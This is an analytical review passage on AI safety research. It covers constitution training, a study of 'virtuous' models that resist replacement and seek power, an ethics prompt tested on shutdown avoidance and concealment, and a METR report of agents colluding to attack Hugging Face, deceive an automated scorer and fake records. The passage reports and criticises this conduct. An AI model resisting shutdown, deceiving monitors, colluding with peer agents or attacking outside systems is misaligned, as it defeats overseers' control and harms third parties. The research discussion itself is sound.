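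For each constitution, they trained one model on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 from many areas of safety. They trained two more models on narrower sets, one in which all 500 safety examples concerned harassment and one in which they all concerned illegal requests. They removed anything about weapons from the harassment set and anything about misinformation from the illegal requests set, to test the models on unseen topics.

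The narrowly trained models became safer across a standard set of harmful requests and on the topics the researchers had removed. They also took on the moral outlook of their constitution. For example, a model with narrow consequentialist training agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. To explain this, the researchers hypothesize that a language model learns from its first training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If so, a seller that has learned only to refuse requests for harassment might also refuse to cheat a customer, because a character who refuses one tends to refuse the other.

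This is a fairly impressive result on new cases, but it doesn't rule out imitation, since the hypothesis is that the model is simulating somebody. The evidence about moral outlook also comes from asking the models whether a statement is "something you would say", and a seller might agree that it has a duty to follow moral rules and still keep the buyer's money. The constitutions that worked best on familiar requests weren't always the best on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who compares them only on familiar cases may choose one that works badly on new ones.

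*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* tests what models do as well as what they say. Del Pinal and colleagues compared a virtue constitution, which encourages honesty, justice, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence, with a subordinate one based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". A third, generic constitution asked the model to be helpful and harmless. The researchers ran the main experiments on Mistral-7B and repeated the comparison on two larger models.

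The researchers first asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, escaping human monitoring and standing their ground. Before any safety training, the Mistral model gave the risky answer 64.7 per cent of the time, and it gave unsafe responses to 96 per cent of harmful requests. After training, the virtuous models gave the most risky answers about power and independence, and the subordinate models gave by far the fewest. On harmful requests, the virtuous models were as safe as the generic ones, and the subordinate models were the least safe. When the researchers then gave virtue training to a generic model that was already safe, its answers about power and independence became riskier.

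The larger models then worked as assistants in fictional organizations. In 240 scenarios, a model learned from its inbox that the organization planned, for instance, to replace it or require approval for its actions. In another 50, a person with apparent authority pressed it over several messages to give up something, such as control of a process. The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate models, but the subordinate models were again more willing to do harm.

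Suppose the owner of a subordinate seller tells it to keep a small shop's payment without shipping the goods. The seller will probably comply, because it was honest in order to serve its owner. A virtuous seller is more likely to refuse, but also more likely to object when its owner decides to replace it. This supports the worry that an agent able to reject bad orders may also reject good ones.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. In the inbox scenarios, a model's score rose if it acted against the decision, which could mean arguing, asking for reconsideration or blackmailing a manager. Asking an employer to reconsider isn't alarming. The people who pressed the models also gave reasons that ranged from arbitrary to fairly good, and an agent with sound judgment should resist some of them. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't reveal such a system's ultimate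 goals. They also didn't compare whether the virtuous models behaved differently when honesty required more sacrifice or when no one was watching, so we can't tell whether those models treated refusing to do harm as an end in itself.

### Asking models to respond from care

A developer can also put moral principles into a model's instructions without training it further. In *I tested whether relational ethics reduces instrumental convergence*, Temple prompted models to perceive the worth of everyone involved and to respond from care rather than compliance. She tested them on *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark for behaviour that would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Its 76 scenarios tempt a model to deceive people, conceal misconduct, avoid shutdown, hack, copy itself or pretend to share its trainers' values. A language model grades the responses.

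Temple tested 24 models without an ethics prompt, with the prompt, and with the prompt plus a memory of related material that the model could retrieve. On average, the models showed unwanted behaviour in 36.4 per cent of responses without the prompt and in 27.9 per cent with the prompt and memory. Concealment fell the most, by about 27 percentage points. Shutdown avoidance hardly changed, falling from 71.7 to 67.1 per cent. Individually, eight models improved significantly, but five got worse, and GPT-5's rate rose by 11 percentage points.

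The prompt changed what the models wrote far more than what they did. Their use of ethical vocabulary rose from 1.9 to 78.1 per cent, but some smaller models used it to justify acts they would have chosen anyway. This is consistent with the prompt mostly leading the models to imitate moral talk, although the large fall in concealment suggests that it sometimes did more.

Temple acknowledges that she designed the scales for ethical engagement herself, doesn't know how the prompt works, and can't show that it differs from any well-written safety prompt. She didn't test an ordinary safety prompt, which would have been the natural comparison. She has also named two different models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the one that responded most strongly. The average reduction is worth trying to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that the models came to care about anyone.

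### Agents that attacked an outside company

Models may behave differently when they have real tools and days to work than they do in written scenarios. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened in July 2026 when OpenAI tested its agents' ability to break into software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

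The agents were told to exploit each target through one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. The agents soon worked out how to produce a passing answer without using that weakness, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions.

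This conduct fits the pattern of following a rule as a means. The agents treated the instruction as something the scorer might enforce, and took great care over the parts of the record they expected it to check. At least 20 per cent expressed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained faked actions, all of them small tests. Yet the agents made little effort to hide their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

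Their motives were partly unselfish. According to METR, the agents realized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One contributed information it described as "not useful to us, but shared pool". Another cancelled a similar experiment after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

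The agents also had rules of their own. They could place a "hold" on shared work or veto another agent's plan, and one agent decided to keep respecting a hold even though it saw many others ignoring it. Another agent, which had found credentials for an outside service, reasoned that it was free to explore them because the group hadn't prohibited it. These agents could evidently follow a rule even when it was somewhat inconvenient, but in these cases they took their rules from the group rather than from the people who had set the task. They may have valued loyalty to their peers, seen that loyalty as a way to get better scores, or copied the habits of human engineering teams.

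METR's account of these motives is uncertain. Its investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR warns that its account may be too charitable as a result. One researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of their apparent altruism. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

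### Disobedience as goal pursuit or as ethical reasoning

Many safety researchers would see the attack as the pursuit of a goal without effective moral constraints. An agent that wants a passing score has reason to deceive the scorer, just as a seller that wants only money has reason to choose an untraceable account. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a related benchmark, which tests whether models sometimes violate human instructions because doing so is more useful for certain goals.

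Boland, in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (2025), interprets some earlier cases very differently. In some safety tests, language models seemed to disobey shutdown commands or did things that were ethically ambiguous or illicit. Boland argues that we should see this behaviour as "early evidence of emerging ethical reasoning" and not as rogue or misaligned. He wants evaluators to assess how well a system judges moral dilemmas instead of treating obedience as a proxy for ethics.

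Boland is right about the proxy, since the subordinate models were the most obedient and also the easiest to misuse. Other researchers have accepted that an agent should sometimes refuse orders. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes levels of refusal, from reflexes that prevent immediate harm up to moral reasoning about alternative plans. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds utilitarian and deontological grounds for abandoning a task into an agent's planning. Because the designers built these principles in, they can see which one made the agent refuse, but this is harder with a language model that refuses to shut down.

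But even if obedience isn't ethics, an agent that disobeys isn't necessarily acting ethically. Staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so refusing to shut down is weak evidence that an agent has a moral one. Suppose the seller resists shutdown because, it says, twenty buyers have paid and are waiting for their orders. Its owner could have another agent ship all twenty. If the seller then accepts shutdown, its concern for the buyers was probably genuine, or at least it understood what such a concern requires. If it finds a new excuse, it probably wanted to keep running.

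An experimenter could also test whether the agent disobeys when it loses something by doing so. For example, the owner might order the seller to rob the small shop and offer it a higher score for doing so. If the seller openly refuses, gives a reason that concerns the shop, and forgoes the higher score, that is better evidence for Boland's view than if it secretly evades shutdown. But the seller might still have learned in training that such refusals usually earn approval.

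The agents in METR's report mostly fail this test. They judged the attack unethical and took part anyway, and many wanted to hide from the scorer how they had got their answers. Boland wrote before these events and needn't defend these agents, since he claims only that some disobedience is ethical. But the agents' sacrifices for one another are hard to explain if each was simply maximizing its own score. They seem to have had something like loyalty, which people often regard as a virtue, but they gave little weight to the company they were attacking. The agent that refused to join is a better example of ethical reasoning, and it was the one that stayed within its instructions.

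Some disobedience may be imitation of human writing rather than the result of a goal or a moral judgment. Human writing is full of people who threaten, bargain and deceive when they are cornered, and a model in a similar position may do what those people do. If so, small changes to the wording of the prompt should change its behavior even when the stakes stay the same.

METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misconduct, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Evidence that OpenAI had rewarded its agents for helping one another would explain where their loyalty came from. Researchers would still have to test whether any of them valued loyalty for its own sake, by offering an agent a better score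 for abandoning its peers when it believed no one would ever know.
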